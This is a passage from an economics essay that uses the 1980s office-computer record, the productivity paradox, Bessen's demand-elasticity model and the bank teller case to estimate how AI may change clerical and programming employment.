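The assumption that 70 percent of typists would have word processors by 1990 required adoption to rise quickly from a low base. In 1983 Honeywell surveyed 1,264 secretaries in information-intensive establishments with at least 100 employees, where office equipment should have been most common. According to Hunt and Hunt, fewer than half had a word processor, memory typewriter or personal computer anywhere in their office area, and fewer than a quarter had one at their own desk. Almost none had direct access to electronic mail. Larger establishments were better equipped, so the whole country must have been further behind.

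The survey shows that a forecaster could not safely assume adoption would progress steadily across all firms, though it does not refute a forecast for 1990. Leontief and Duchin applied the same adoption rate to every industry and size of firm. Banks and insurers already had much of the equipment, which could not save the same typing hours again.

Market forecasts were little help because they came mostly from equipment vendors or consultants who sold information to vendors. Roessner thought this could bias them toward rapid adoption. International Data Corporation counted 18.5 million electronic keyboards in American offices at the end of 1983, about one for every three white-collar workers, and forecast 54 million by 1987. Roessner suggested comparing the spending a forecast implied with what firms had been spending. Office equipment had risen from 6 percent of business investment in equipment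 in 1970 to nearly 15 percent in 1983. One vendor-market forecast for 1995 required that share to reach 20 percent, which he found plausible. A forecast that passes this test can still be wrong about how many hours of work computers save, since a firm can buy a computer and leave it idle.

### The productivity paradox

If office machines saved as much labor as Leontief and Duchin assumed, output per hour should have risen quickly in the industries that bought the most of them. Finance was the obvious industry to check because office machines made up 41 percent of its equipment spending in 1980, by Roessner's figures. Hunt and Hunt found that from the late 1960s, investment per employee grew about five times as much in finance and insurance as in private business generally.

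Output per hour in banking, insurance and credit agencies still grew more slowly than the private average between 1958 and 1983, and in credit agencies it fell slightly. A bank's output is harder to measure than a steel mill's, so faulty statistics could be part of the explanation. But a special Bureau of Labor Statistics productivity index for banks, based on the services they provided and the hours people actually worked, also grew slightly more slowly than the national average between 1967 and 1980.

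In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists called this the productivity paradox. In the mid-1990s American productivity growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year to nearly 3 percent. Economists credited much of the increase to computers, both because they had become much cheaper to make and because other industries had learned to use them. Growth slowed again about ten years later.

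The usual explanation for the delay is that firms have to reorganize around a new technology before they benefit from it. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares computers with electric motors, which factories installed gradually while they redesigned their layouts and production processes. It cites work by the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on why spending on this kind of reorganization changes the timing of measured productivity. While a firm is writing software, training staff and changing procedures, it pays people for work that does not yet add to recorded output.

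Hunt and Hunt were right that the evidence in 1986 showed no office productivity revolution, but the number of typists fell steeply soon afterward. Slow productivity growth over twenty years showed that offices had not yet saved much labor, but forecasters could not tell from it that large savings were coming soon.

### Setting the inputs for AI

Most estimates of how much working time AI affects start with the tasks that the Department of Labor lists for each occupation. Researchers judge which of these a language model could speed up and report the share. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading that share can be as a measure of time. On a widely used measure, 44 percent of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to AI, including treatment plans and record keeping, but the paper estimates that those tasks take only 16 percent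 of the therapist's hours. Leontief and Duchin had already weighted tasks by time when they counted typing as 39 percent of secretaries' time.

To estimate the hours, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the frequency of each task from government surveys of workers. They repeatedly asked a language model which of two tasks takes longer, then solved for durations that fit those rankings and add up to a working day. Weighting tasks by time lowered measured exposure for most occupations and raised it for the most exposed. The weighting also replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, shifting the list from clerical work toward analytical jobs. The durations depend on a language model's rankings, although the researchers checked them against data from workers in several occupations. Still, a forecaster who takes an exposure score for clerks from a task list without time weights should expect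 it to be off, possibly by a lot.

The labor a machine saves can be estimated from trials. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that most studies of particular tasks find productivity gains of 15 to 50 percent, in work ranging from customer support to law. If these are gains in output per hour, the same work takes 13 to 33 percent less time. But in one randomized trial in 2025, experienced programmers were 19 percent less productive with AI agents. Most of the trials are already out of date because they tested early chatbots and tools that complete a line of code.

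Demirer and colleagues measured how quickly AI tools' effect on programmers' output has grown. They followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar programmer a year earlier. Programmers made 40 percent more commits (saved bundles of changes to a program) with autocomplete alone. The cumulative gain was 140 percent with agents that write code alongside the programmer and 180 percent with agents that work alone.

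The gain shrank at each later stage of the work. The table gives the total effect of all three kinds of tool. It also gives the time saved per unit that this effect would imply if programmers kept working the same hours.

| What is counted | Output compared with before | Implied saving of time |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 94% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 64% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times | 60% |
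| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times | 23% |

A forecaster could pick any of these figures as the saving from AI in programming, just as Leontief and Duchin could pick among savings of 20, 50 and 80 percent. Releases are the best guide so far to labor saved per unit of output, because they are the closest to what a customer pays for. But even they may overstate the saving, since Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months.

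They attribute the shrinkage to the steps that people still carry out, such as reviewing AI-written code before it joins a program and deciding what to release. They estimate that generating code and this human work are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A firm therefore can't make up for scarce reviewers by generating more code, and even unlimited free code would raise output by only a limited amount. The limit moves if AI takes over reviewing, as has begun to happen with the shift from autocomplete to autonomous agents.

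Figures for the *share of workers using AI* vary even more, depending on what counts as use. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's presentation to the World Bank, reports that around 2024 about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. It puts the resulting productivity gain at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. These gains follow the hours-saved formula, since each is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours.

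The Washington Examiner's *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* summarizes business surveys in which experiments with AI spread rapidly but use in daily operations was uneven. Programmers are much further along. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written code in 30 million contributions. They estimated that AI was writing 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States at the end of 2024, about two and a half years after the first widely used coding assistant came out.

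Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, on the same research, reports that the least experienced programmers used AI most, while the productivity gains went to experienced ones. The formula multiplies the average saving by the share of users, which assumes the two are unrelated, so it overestimates the labor saved if the heaviest users save the least.

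The evidence supports a wide range of estimates of how much labor AI could save in a clerical job. Suppose claims clerks spend 60 percent of their time on tasks that AI can speed up. If 40 percent of them use it and save 13 percent of that time, the hours needed fall by 3 percent, which ordinary growth in claims would hide. If 90 percent use it and save 64 percent, the hours needed fall by 35 percent, and claims would have to grow by more than half to keep the same number of jobs.

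General AI would push the time affected toward 100 percent, because it could do nearly all the clerks' tasks and leave people only to check the results. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm hands a task to AI when computing plus human review and correction costs less than having a person do it. If review took a tenth of the original time, the saving would be 90 percent. To keep the same number of jobs, the amount of work would have to grow by 82 percent if half of all firms used such a system, and tenfold if every firm did. With savings that large, the forecast depends mostly on how fast firms adopt the system.

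### The case for slow diffusion

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly comes from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, though they don't expect AI research to stall. They divide AI's spread into four stages: a new capability, a product that uses it, early users learning to work with the product, and organizations and laws adapting to it. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes only some of them. In a May 2026 post, they argue that the need to build products, change workflows and navigate regulation makes rapid, widespread job displacement unlikely.

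The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but access is a poor guide to how long they use it or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. About 12 percent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks.

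Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that earlier software has already sped up the easy parts of most office work, so AI often improves a step that wasn't limiting the overall pace. Demirer and colleagues' results for programmers fit this argument well.

The evidence about thinking models is weaker than it looks, though. Kapoor and Narayanan report that use of those models rose dramatically once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. They take this as proof that product design matters, but it is also a case of a software update removing a barrier that had lasted a year.

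### The case for fast diffusion

AI runs on computers that offices already have. In the 1980s an employer had to buy a machine for every desk and then spend about as much again on training and implementation. Today an employer can give a whole department access to an AI system in an afternoon. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blog post by oliviahelens that disputes the view that AI will spread slowly, quotes a comparison in which generative AI reached 40 percent of people in two years and personal computers reached 20 percent in three. The comparison comes with a caveat about hours of use, and Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to counting users fully applies to it. But they accept that instant deployment has removed one of the steps that used to delay the spread of new technology.

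AI may also do much of its own installation. Most of the hidden costs King and Kraemer listed were for the labor of choosing and maintaining software, managing data and connecting systems. AI agents can write the connecting code, clean up records and operate old programs through the same screens employees use. If they do this well, adopting AI will get cheaper as AI improves, which was never true of word processors.

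Managers report both kinds of obstacle. In the Washington Examiner's surveys, they cite fragmented data and computer systems that can't exchange information, which a capable agent could largely fix. They also cite organizational change, which an agent could not accomplish alone because it has no power to change who is liable for a wrong decision or to persuade a department to give up its budget. New firms could avoid some of these obstacles by starting without the old arrangements, but that route has been slow. Esposito and Zhang calculate that firms founded in 1978 or later took twenty years to reach 42 percent of American payroll employment.

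People who run AI companies tend to expect fast change. In a Carnegie Endowment map of the debate, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI are among those who think AI will reliably complete many work tasks within five to ten years, while Kapoor, Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu expect it to take longer. AI executives have the same interest in fast adoption as the vendors whose forecasts Roessner distrusted. But some of the map's reasons for expecting slower change, such as brittleness and trouble with unusual cases, are limits of AI itself and matter less as it improves. Organizational friction is the reason most likely to last. Kapoor and Narayanan say they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

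AI seems likely to spread faster than office computers did, first in work that is already digital and easy to check, and much later where the law or a professional body requires a person. A forecast should therefore use different adoption dates for different industries, which Leontief and Duchin did not do.

The pace of labor saving affects employment even when the eventual saving is the same. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden gain in AI efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent at once, because products already on the market take time to expand. When the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by about a quarter of a percent and then recover.

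### What would settle the dispute

Employment statistics will be among the last evidence of which forecasts are right. Esposito and Zhang found no link between an industry's exposure to language models and its job losses or gains through the first quarter of 2026. Their model predicts this result while adoption is gradual, but a theory in which AI has no effect on payrolls would predict it too. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* similarly notes that earlier technologies appeared in economic data years or decades after they arrived.

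The share of working hours in which people use AI would show it sooner, particularly if statisticians measured that share every few months for each occupation and separated drafting help from tasks that AI completes alone. If the slow view is right, the share should rise gradually from its 2024 level of 0.5 to 3.5 percent, even as the number of users levels off. If the fast view is right, it should rise steeply within a year or two of each large improvement in agents.

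Spending on implementation is another good test, and firms already have the figures in their accounts. In the 1980s it roughly matched spending on equipment. If AI does its own integration, firms should spend far less on consultants, training and custom software for each dollar of AI they buy. Small firms should also catch up with large ones, which Honeywell did not find.

The earliest evidence comes from programming, where researchers can already compare how much code programmers write with how much they release. If releases begin to catch up with commits while the number of human reviewers stays the same, AI is removing the bottleneck. If the gap persists through several more generations of tools, that would support Kapoor and Narayanan's view, at least for work that a person has to approve.

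## Estimating how much more work gets done when it becomes cheaper

The insurer's word processors cut the labor needed for 1,000 letters from 400 hours to 240, so all ten typists keep their jobs only if the insurer starts sending about 1,670 letters a week. Hunt and Hunt objected that Leontief and Duchin, like Roessner, assumed that office machines would change radically but that customers would not buy more when prices fell as a result.

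### When cheaper work means more jobs

The economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the condition for jobs to grow from two simple equations. Let L be the amount of labor in an industry and A the output per worker, so that output is A × L. Assume that labor is the only cost and that competition forces firms to pass on every saving. The price p is then the wage divided by output per worker, p = w/A. Customers buy a quantity D(p) that depends on the price, and firms produce what customers buy, so D(p) = A × L. Dividing both sides by A gives

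*L = D(p) / A*

A better machine raises A, so each unit takes less work, but the price also falls and customers buy more units. If A rises by 1 percent, the price falls by about 1 percent and customers buy ε percent more, where ε is the demand elasticity. Labor therefore changes by about ε − 1 percent, so jobs grow if ε is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

Suppose the insurer's typing pool sold its letters on the open market and typists cost $20 an hour. The cost of a letter would fall from $8 to $4.80. With an elasticity of 2, customers would order 2,778 letters instead of 1,000. These would take 667 hours to type, enough work for almost 17 typists. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers would order 1,291 letters, enough work for fewer than eight typists.

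Elasticity is defined for a price change of one percent, so multiplying it by a large price cut gives the wrong answer. With an elasticity of 1 and a 40 percent price cut, multiplying gives 1,400 letters and an apparent loss of jobs. Applying the elasticity to one small price cut after another gives 1,667 letters, which is enough work for exactly ten typists.

The insurer sells policies, and typing is only a small part of their cost. If typing makes up 20 percent of the price, saving 40 percent of the typing lowers the price by only 8 percent. Even with an elasticity of 2, the insurer sells just 18 percent more policies and needs seven typists. If it keeps half of the saving as profit, the price falls by 4 percent and it needs six or seven typists.

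| Demand elasticity | Typing is the whole price | Typing is 20% of the price | Typing is 20%, half the saving kept as profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.7 typists | 6.3 typists | 6.1 typists |
| 1 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 7.1 | 6.5 |

When savings are small, an occupation gains jobs only if elasticity × labor's share of the price × the share of the saving passed on exceeds 1. If typing is a fifth of the price, the elasticity must be above 5 for typists to gain jobs, or above 10 if the insurer keeps half the saving. Few clerical occupations make up a large part of the price of anything, so this condition is much harder to meet than the simple rule.

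Firms can also give a more productive group of workers some of other employees' work. When desktop publishing arrived, graphic designers took over page composition from typesetters. Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) compares American occupations since 1980 and finds that average computer use was associated with 1.7 percent faster job growth a year. But an occupation grew more slowly when other workers in its industry used computers, and the net gain was only 0.45 percent a year. Bessen notes that some other factor may have caused even that gain. Both effects applied to secretaries, who used computers heavily but lost typing to managers who also had computers.

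### How demand fills up

An elasticity measured today may not hold after a large fall in price. Bessen estimated elasticities for three American manufacturing industries at the start and end of long periods, but he calls the results very rough.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Automobiles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

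Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, which by L = D/A implies that the industry needed more than three times as much labor. The late elasticities imply that employment falls as productivity rises. American mills making broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Some of that loss came from imports, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

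This happens because people put a product to its most valuable uses first. Bessen writes that the average adult had one set of clothes in the early nineteenth century. As cloth got cheaper, people bought a second set, and later curtains and upholstery. By the mid-twentieth century most closets were full, so another price cut sold little extra cloth.

He models the value of a product's possible uses to buyers as a distribution, and assumes people buy for every use worth more than the price. One distribution he considers, the exponential, has many low-value uses and a few high-value ones. It makes the arithmetic easy because the elasticity equals the price divided by the average value of a use. In the table below, the average use is worth 1, wages stay the same, and output per worker doubles with each row.

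| Price | Share of possible uses people buy for | Elasticity | Labor needed (peak = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 14% | 2 | 74 |
| 1 | 37% | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.5 | 82 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 0.25 | 53 |
| 0.125 | 88% | 0.125 | 30 |

Employment rises and then falls, even though productivity grows at a constant rate. Bessen fitted a similar distribution, the lognormal, to the history of cloth, steel and cars, and it closely matched actual demand. The model leaves out close substitutes and new products, which can raise or lower demand.

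A forecaster can use this to roughly estimate the elasticity of demand without price data. Demand is probably elastic if most people who would benefit from a service do without it because of the cost, and probably inelastic if nearly everyone already has as much as they want.

### Bank tellers

Bank tellers are the best-known case of demand saving office jobs. Chemical Bank installed the first American cash machine on Long Island in 1969. According to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), there were about 100,000 machines by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015. The number of tellers had not fallen by 2011, when President Obama cited the machines as an example of businesses learning to manage with fewer workers.

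Bessen (2015) gave what is now the standard explanation. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run by reducing the number of tellers the average urban branch needed from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks then opened more branches to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose 43 percent. The remaining tellers also spent more of their time on selling and advice.

But together these two figures imply a decline in teller jobs. Going from 20 tellers to 13 leaves 65 percent of the jobs at each branch, and 0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93. Another common version of the story, in which tellers per branch fall from 21 to 13 and the number of branches grows by 40 percent, gives 0.87. The standard explanation therefore implies that urban branches lost between 7 and 13 percent of their teller jobs. It explains why the loss was much smaller than a third, but not why the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted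 6 percent more tellers in 2000 than in 1988.

The longer record shows when the growth happened. The counts below come from different surveys, so small differences between them mean little.

| Year | Tellers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 290,000 | Household survey, in Hunt and Hunt |
| 1982 | 561,000 | Household survey, in Hunt and Hunt |
| 2000 | 555,000 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 2010 | about 600,000 | Ford School |
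| 2016 | 502,700 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, in CareerPlanner |

*Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, correctly says that the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010. But Hunt and Hunt's figures put nearly all of that rise before 1982, when cash machines were still fairly scarce. Over the next three decades, as the machines spread, the number of tellers grew very little while total employment grew a great deal. Cash machines may have helped preserve teller jobs, but they can't explain why the number doubled.

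Several things other than cheaper urban branches added teller jobs after 1988. The 43 percent covers only urban areas and ends in 2004, but banks kept opening offices for another five years. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, counted 89,814 offices in 2004, and Finextra's *Branches hold strong in face of digital onslaught* gives a peak of 99,550 in 2009. The number of small branches inside shops was growing especially fast, by 12 percent between 2003 and 2004. Tellers also seem to have moved from part-time to full-time work. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's database, shows that full-time tellers rose 25 percent, from 274,000 in 2000 to 342,000 in 2007, much faster than the total number of tellers. This helps explain Bessen's report that "full-time equivalent" tellers, a measure based on hours worked, had grown by 2 percent a year since 2000.

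Looser branching laws also appear to have increased the number of bank offices, according to the FDIC's *Branch Banking Remains Prevalent Despite the Growth of Online and Mobile Banking*. For much of the twentieth century, American law limited how many branches a bank could open and where. States and Congress relaxed these limits in the 1980s and 1990s, and a 1994 federal act let banks open branches across state lines. In a footnote, Bessen partly attributes a surge in bank employment from the 1970s to the early 1980s to deregulation. Banks then cut jobs during the savings and loan crisis, when many lenders failed, and later began hiring again.

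Deregulation makes it hard to calculate an elasticity from the teller case. If tellers' pay were the entire cost of a branch, and lower costs caused all 43 percent of the growth in urban branches, the elasticity would be about 0.8. If it were half the cost, the elasticity would be about 1.9. Bessen could therefore be right that banks' demand for branches was elastic, and urban branches would still have lost teller jobs, because the savings applied to only part of the cost. Both estimates would be lower if deregulation caused some of the new branches.

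The growth in branches also doesn't show that customers wanted more of what tellers did. The average office handled 11,700 teller transactions a month in 1992 and 6,400 in 2013, according to a study Finextra describes. The number of offices would have had to grow by 83 percent to keep total transactions steady, so the total probably fell. Banks opened branches partly to take customers from one another, which adds jobs only as long as each bank thinks another branch will win enough customers to justify its cost.

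### What mobile banking changed

The FDIC (2015) found that there were 94,725 bank offices in 2014, 5 percent below the peak but more per person than at any time before 1977. Visiting a teller was still the most common way for households to use their accounts. But one survey reported by Finextra found that only 19 percent of people under 30 had visited a branch in the previous week, compared with 29 percent of people aged 30 to 49.

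The steep decline in teller jobs had probably already begun. The Bureau of Labor Statistics profile that CareerPlanner reposted lists 502,700 tellers in 2016, around 100,000 fewer than the Ford School's figure for 2010. The profile attributes the decline to online and mobile banking, which let customers deposit a check by photographing it, and projects a further 8 percent decline by 2026. The Bureau now projects a 13 percent decline between 2025 and 2035, but still expects 26,800 openings a year, all to replace tellers who leave.

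Cash machines and mobile banking both took over tellers' tasks, but they had opposite effects on demand for branches. In terms of L = D/A, cash machines raised A because each branch needed fewer tellers. They also gave banks a reason to open branches, since each one cost less to run. Mobile banking lowered D because customers no longer needed a branch nearby, and making branches cheaper could not offset that drop.

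A forecaster in 2005 could have estimated the elasticity for bank branches correctly and still missed their later decline, because elasticity measures the response to a lower price, not whether customers will find another way to get the same service. The risk that customers will switch in this way may be the larger one for clerical jobs that connect customers with an organization's records, such as reservation agents and many customer service representatives. An AI agent with direct access to a company's database could reduce the need for call centers, as banking by phone did for branches.

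### More drafts and more records

Most clerical work has no outside customer and no price. A manager who wants a letter redrafted only has to wait and use some of a secretary's time. Word processors reduced both, which led to extra drafts.

A few extra drafts per letter can use up the labor saved. The insurer's typists saved 9.6 minutes a letter. If a round of corrections takes four minutes, an average of 2.4 extra rounds per letter uses up all of that time, even though the insurer still sends only 1,000 letters.

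Spreadsheets had a similar effect. Hunt and Hunt wrote that spreadsheets gave managers a new range of tables and graphs to ask for. Personal computers let managers have calculations they had always wanted but nobody had time to run on the company's mainframe. Hunt and Hunt doubted that any manager was ever satisfied with the information available. They also argued that goods and services were changing, so producing a car or an insurance policy took more information processing than before.

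Leontief and Duchin explicitly left extra drafting out of their forecast. That was defensible if they wanted to measure what the machines could do, but it overstated the threat to typists. A forecaster who includes the extra drafts should count them only once, either as a reduction in the hours saved per finished letter or as an increase in the number of drafts demanded.

Some of this work was useful and some was surely wasted, and the employment figures do not distinguish between them. The difference matters for a long-range forecast because a firm under pressure to cut costs can stop producing the wasted drafts without losing sales.

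### Where 4.1 million clerical jobs came from

The number of clerical workers rose by 4.1 million between 1972 and 1982, from 14.3 million to 18.4 million. Hunt and Hunt divided the increase into three parts. They first calculated what the increase would have been if clerical employment had grown by 21.1 percent, the same rate as total employment. They then added or subtracted jobs according to whether the industries that employed clerks had grown faster or slower than total employment. The remainder came from changes in staffing ratios.

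| Industry | Clerical jobs added | General growth | Industry mix | Staffing ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4,120,000 | 3,029,000 | 625,000 | 466,000 |
| Services | 1,782,000 | 781,000 | 605,000 | 396,000 |
| Finance | 743,000 | 424,000 | 457,000 | −138,000 |
| Retail trade | 741,000 | 444,000 | 45,000 | 252,000 |
| Durable goods manufacturing | 161,000 | 286,000 | −244,000 | 119,000 |
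| Public administration | 149,000 | 355,000 | −53,000 | −153,000 |

Almost three-quarters of the new clerical jobs came from the growth of the whole economy. Cheaper office work could have contributed to the other two parts, industry mix and staffing ratios. If it lowered prices in finance and services, those industries would have grown faster and changed the industry mix. Extra drafts and records would have raised staffing ratios. But both parts also have other causes. Service industries were growing for many reasons, and layoffs of factory workers in the 1982 recession raised the clerical share of the remaining jobs. Cashiers, whom Hunt and Hunt counted as clerical, account for about 685,000 of the 4.1 million jobs and have little to do with paperwork.

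The staffing ratio figure is net of the clerical labor that machines saved, so it probably understates how much paperwork grew. Clerical staffing ratios rose enough to add 466,000 jobs despite those savings, so the extra work must have more than offset them. Finance, which had the most machines, was an exception.

Hunt and Hunt warn that their calculation does not establish cause and effect, but it gives a sense of proportion. A forecaster in 1972 who perfectly estimated how customers and managers would respond to cheaper office work, but forecast the economy poorly, would have missed most of the increase.

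The problem with using this for AI is that general growth here means growth in total employment, not output. This measure treats the hiring of other kinds of workers as given. That was reasonable when computers affected some occupations much more than others. If AI can do most cognitive work, the economy could produce much more without employing more people, and the largest of the three parts could be zero or negative.

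### Why general AI could break the link

The response to cheaper work could weaken in three ways, and general AI makes all of them more likely.

Demand can run out sooner than a constant elasticity implies. In the table of uses and prices, a market that starts at a price of 2 has an elasticity of 2. If AI raised output per worker tenfold and the price fell to 0.2, labor would fall by about 40 percent, because people would soon have bought most of what they wanted. A forecaster who assumed the elasticity would stay at 2 would instead predict ten times as many jobs. Weavers went through a comparable fall in price over generations. AI could cause one within a few years, and firms need time to expand even where demand exists.

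Bessen argues that faster technical change means faster job growth as long as demand is elastic, but he accepts that a rapid fall in costs would lower the elasticity. He limits his analysis to ten or twenty years partly for this reason. He published it in 2019, so a forecast for 2040 is outside its range.

Machines can also do the extra work themselves. Bessen reports that power looms cut the weaving time for each yard of cloth by 98 percent. Mills still hired more weavers, because each yard took a little of a weaver's time and people bought far more cloth. He says that demand no longer affects employment in an occupation once machines have replaced people completely. He found only one clear case of complete replacement among the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operators, but the machines of that period could do only some of the tasks in most jobs.

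When AI leaves people only a small role, the effect on jobs depends partly on their share of the total cost. If a claims clerk has to approve every decision and computing costs almost nothing, the clerk's time is still nearly the entire cost of a claim, and employment depends on the elasticity in the usual way. If computing, data and software make up 90 percent of the cost, the clerk's share is only 10 percent, and any further saving of the clerk's time would reduce employment unless the elasticity were above 10. Forecasters therefore need to estimate what AI costs to run as well as what it can do.

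Most of the evidence so far is about individual tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured how exposed workers' tasks were to AI and machine learning between 2010 and 2023, and found that employers later wanted less labor for the more exposed tasks. Employment in an occupation could still grow if demand created enough work in its other tasks, but not if AI could do those tasks too.

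Finally, people who lose their jobs or take a pay cut buy less. The simple formula assumes that incomes stay constant while prices fall. That is reasonable for one industry, since the insurer's typists buy very few of its policies, but not if most industries save labor at the same time. In Bessen's model, demand responds to income as strongly as to price, provided that people value an extra hour of leisure the same whatever they earn. So the markets where price cuts create the most jobs would also lose the most demand when wages fall. If prices and customers' pay both fell by 20 percent, customers could afford no more than before.

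### Rising real incomes

The usual reply is that prices and pay need not fall together. If cheaper office work lowers insurance premiums, customers can spend the savings on other things, even if nobody wants a second policy. Any savings the insurer keeps become income that its owners can spend. An economy that produces more must generate more income for somebody. Hunt and Hunt made a version of this argument in 1986, expecting lower prices and growing incomes to increase demand for services. They added that technical change had historically raised living standards without leaving millions of people permanently unemployed.

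This is a strong argument against the idea that AI would leave nobody able to buy what it produces. It is incomplete as an argument about jobs, because extra spending employs people only if it goes to goods and services that still need human labor. Displaced workers may also be unable to spend more if most of the gains go to the owners of AI systems, who may save a larger share of their income. Working out how an economy run mostly by AI would divide its income requires formal models. But a forecast for the next few years, while AI still does only part of the work, would be too pessimistic if it left out the demand created by rising real incomes.

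### Where demand may be elastic

Bessen suggests finance and health care as services where demand could still be highly elastic. In health care, many people put off treatment because of cost, and doctors' offices could do much more monitoring and follow-up if it took less staff time. Legal help is another plausible case, since many people handle a dispute or a will without a lawyer. Bessen reports that the number of paralegals grew strongly after software began searching documents for lawsuits in the late 1990s, though growth in litigation could explain some of that. Demirer and colleagues found a rise in new apps but no resulting increase in total use in the first three months, which makes software look like a less promising candidate than it first did.

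Demand for many kinds of clerical work, by contrast, depends little on its price. An employer needs one payslip per employee per payday, however cheap payslips become. The number of claims an insurer handles depends on how many accidents its customers have, and a hospital sends roughly one bill per treatment. For payroll, claims and billing clerks, a forecaster should start with an elasticity close to zero and predict growth in the work from the number of employees, policies or patients.

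Customer inquiries are less predictable. People who gave up on a long telephone queue may ask many more questions if somebody answers immediately. This helps human representatives only if enough of the new questions reach them, and the calls that increase are mostly the ones AI answers alone. If the number of inquiries triples and AI resolves 80 percent of them, people handle 60 percent as many as before.

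## Estimating which tasks stay with people

Extra demand creates work for people only if each extra letter or claim still takes some of a person's time. The next step in a forecast is therefore to estimate which of a job's tasks people will keep doing. Computers usually took over only part of a clerical job, and the rest often became more valuable. A secretary who no longer retypes letters can spend the afternoon untangling her manager's calendar, which may be worth more to the firm than the typing was. This compensating mechanism works within the job, so it doesn't depend on finding new customers.

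### Tasks with rules and tasks without

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided tasks into *routine* and *nonroutine*, a distinction that most later forecasts use. A task is routine if people can write down every step, so that a programmer can turn the steps into instructions. It is nonroutine if people can do it without being able to explain how. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, trace the idea of such tasks to Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell."

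Routine tasks can be hard for people. Adding up 500 invoices without a mistake is hard for a person but simple to program. Almost anyone can hear that a caller is angry, but for decades no programmer could write adequate rules for detecting it.

Typing was nearly all of a typist's job but less than half of a secretary's. Secretaries spent the rest of their time handling callers and appointments and anticipating which papers their managers would want, and nobody could write rules for those tasks. The number of typists fell steeply years before the number of secretaries did.

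Bookkeepers and accountants both added up columns of figures. Software took over the posting and totaling that filled a bookkeeper's day, but an accountant still had to decide how to treat an odd transaction and explain it to the client. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) reports that the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018. In 2013, the researchers Frey and Osborne listed accountants among 37 occupations that they judged existing technology could fully automate. Three years later, Bessen pointed out that machines had completely replaced none of the 37.

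File clerks and customer service representatives both looked up records. File clerks also sorted paper into folders by rule, and searchable documents removed the need for most of that sorting. Before looking up a record, a customer service representative has to work out what went wrong from a customer's muddled account. That job still employs millions of people.

The distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks is a better guide to what computers could do than to what firms used them for. Bessen examined 383 occupations between 1984 and 2003 and found that having many routine tasks did not by itself predict computer use. Occupations with a lot of abstract work, such as planning and mathematics, used computers more. He argues that firms save more by automating an hour of an accountant's arithmetic than an hour of a file clerk's, because the accountant's time costs more. A forecaster should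 therefore weight each task by the worker's pay as well as by the time it takes.

### Higher demands on the clerks who remained

If the leftover tasks gained value, employment should have held up in occupations that used computers heavily. Bessen tested this on 317 occupations, using census data for 1980, 1990 and 2000 and a similar survey for 2013. He measured computer use by the share of workers who told a government survey that they used a computer at work, which averaged 42 percent. The small net gain in jobs he reported comes from these estimates. He also checked whether job growth had led occupations to use more computers, and found that growth in one decade did not predict computer use in the next.

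The gains went mainly to better-paid occupations. In the best-paid quarter of occupations, 70 percent of workers used computers, compared with 17 percent in the worst-paid quarter. The net effect on the worst-paid quarter was a loss of 0.43 percent of jobs a year, which compounds to about 13 percent over 33 years, because computer users in other occupations took over some of its work. Administrative support and sales jobs also tended to grow more slowly with computer use, though employers were moving many of them abroad at the same time.

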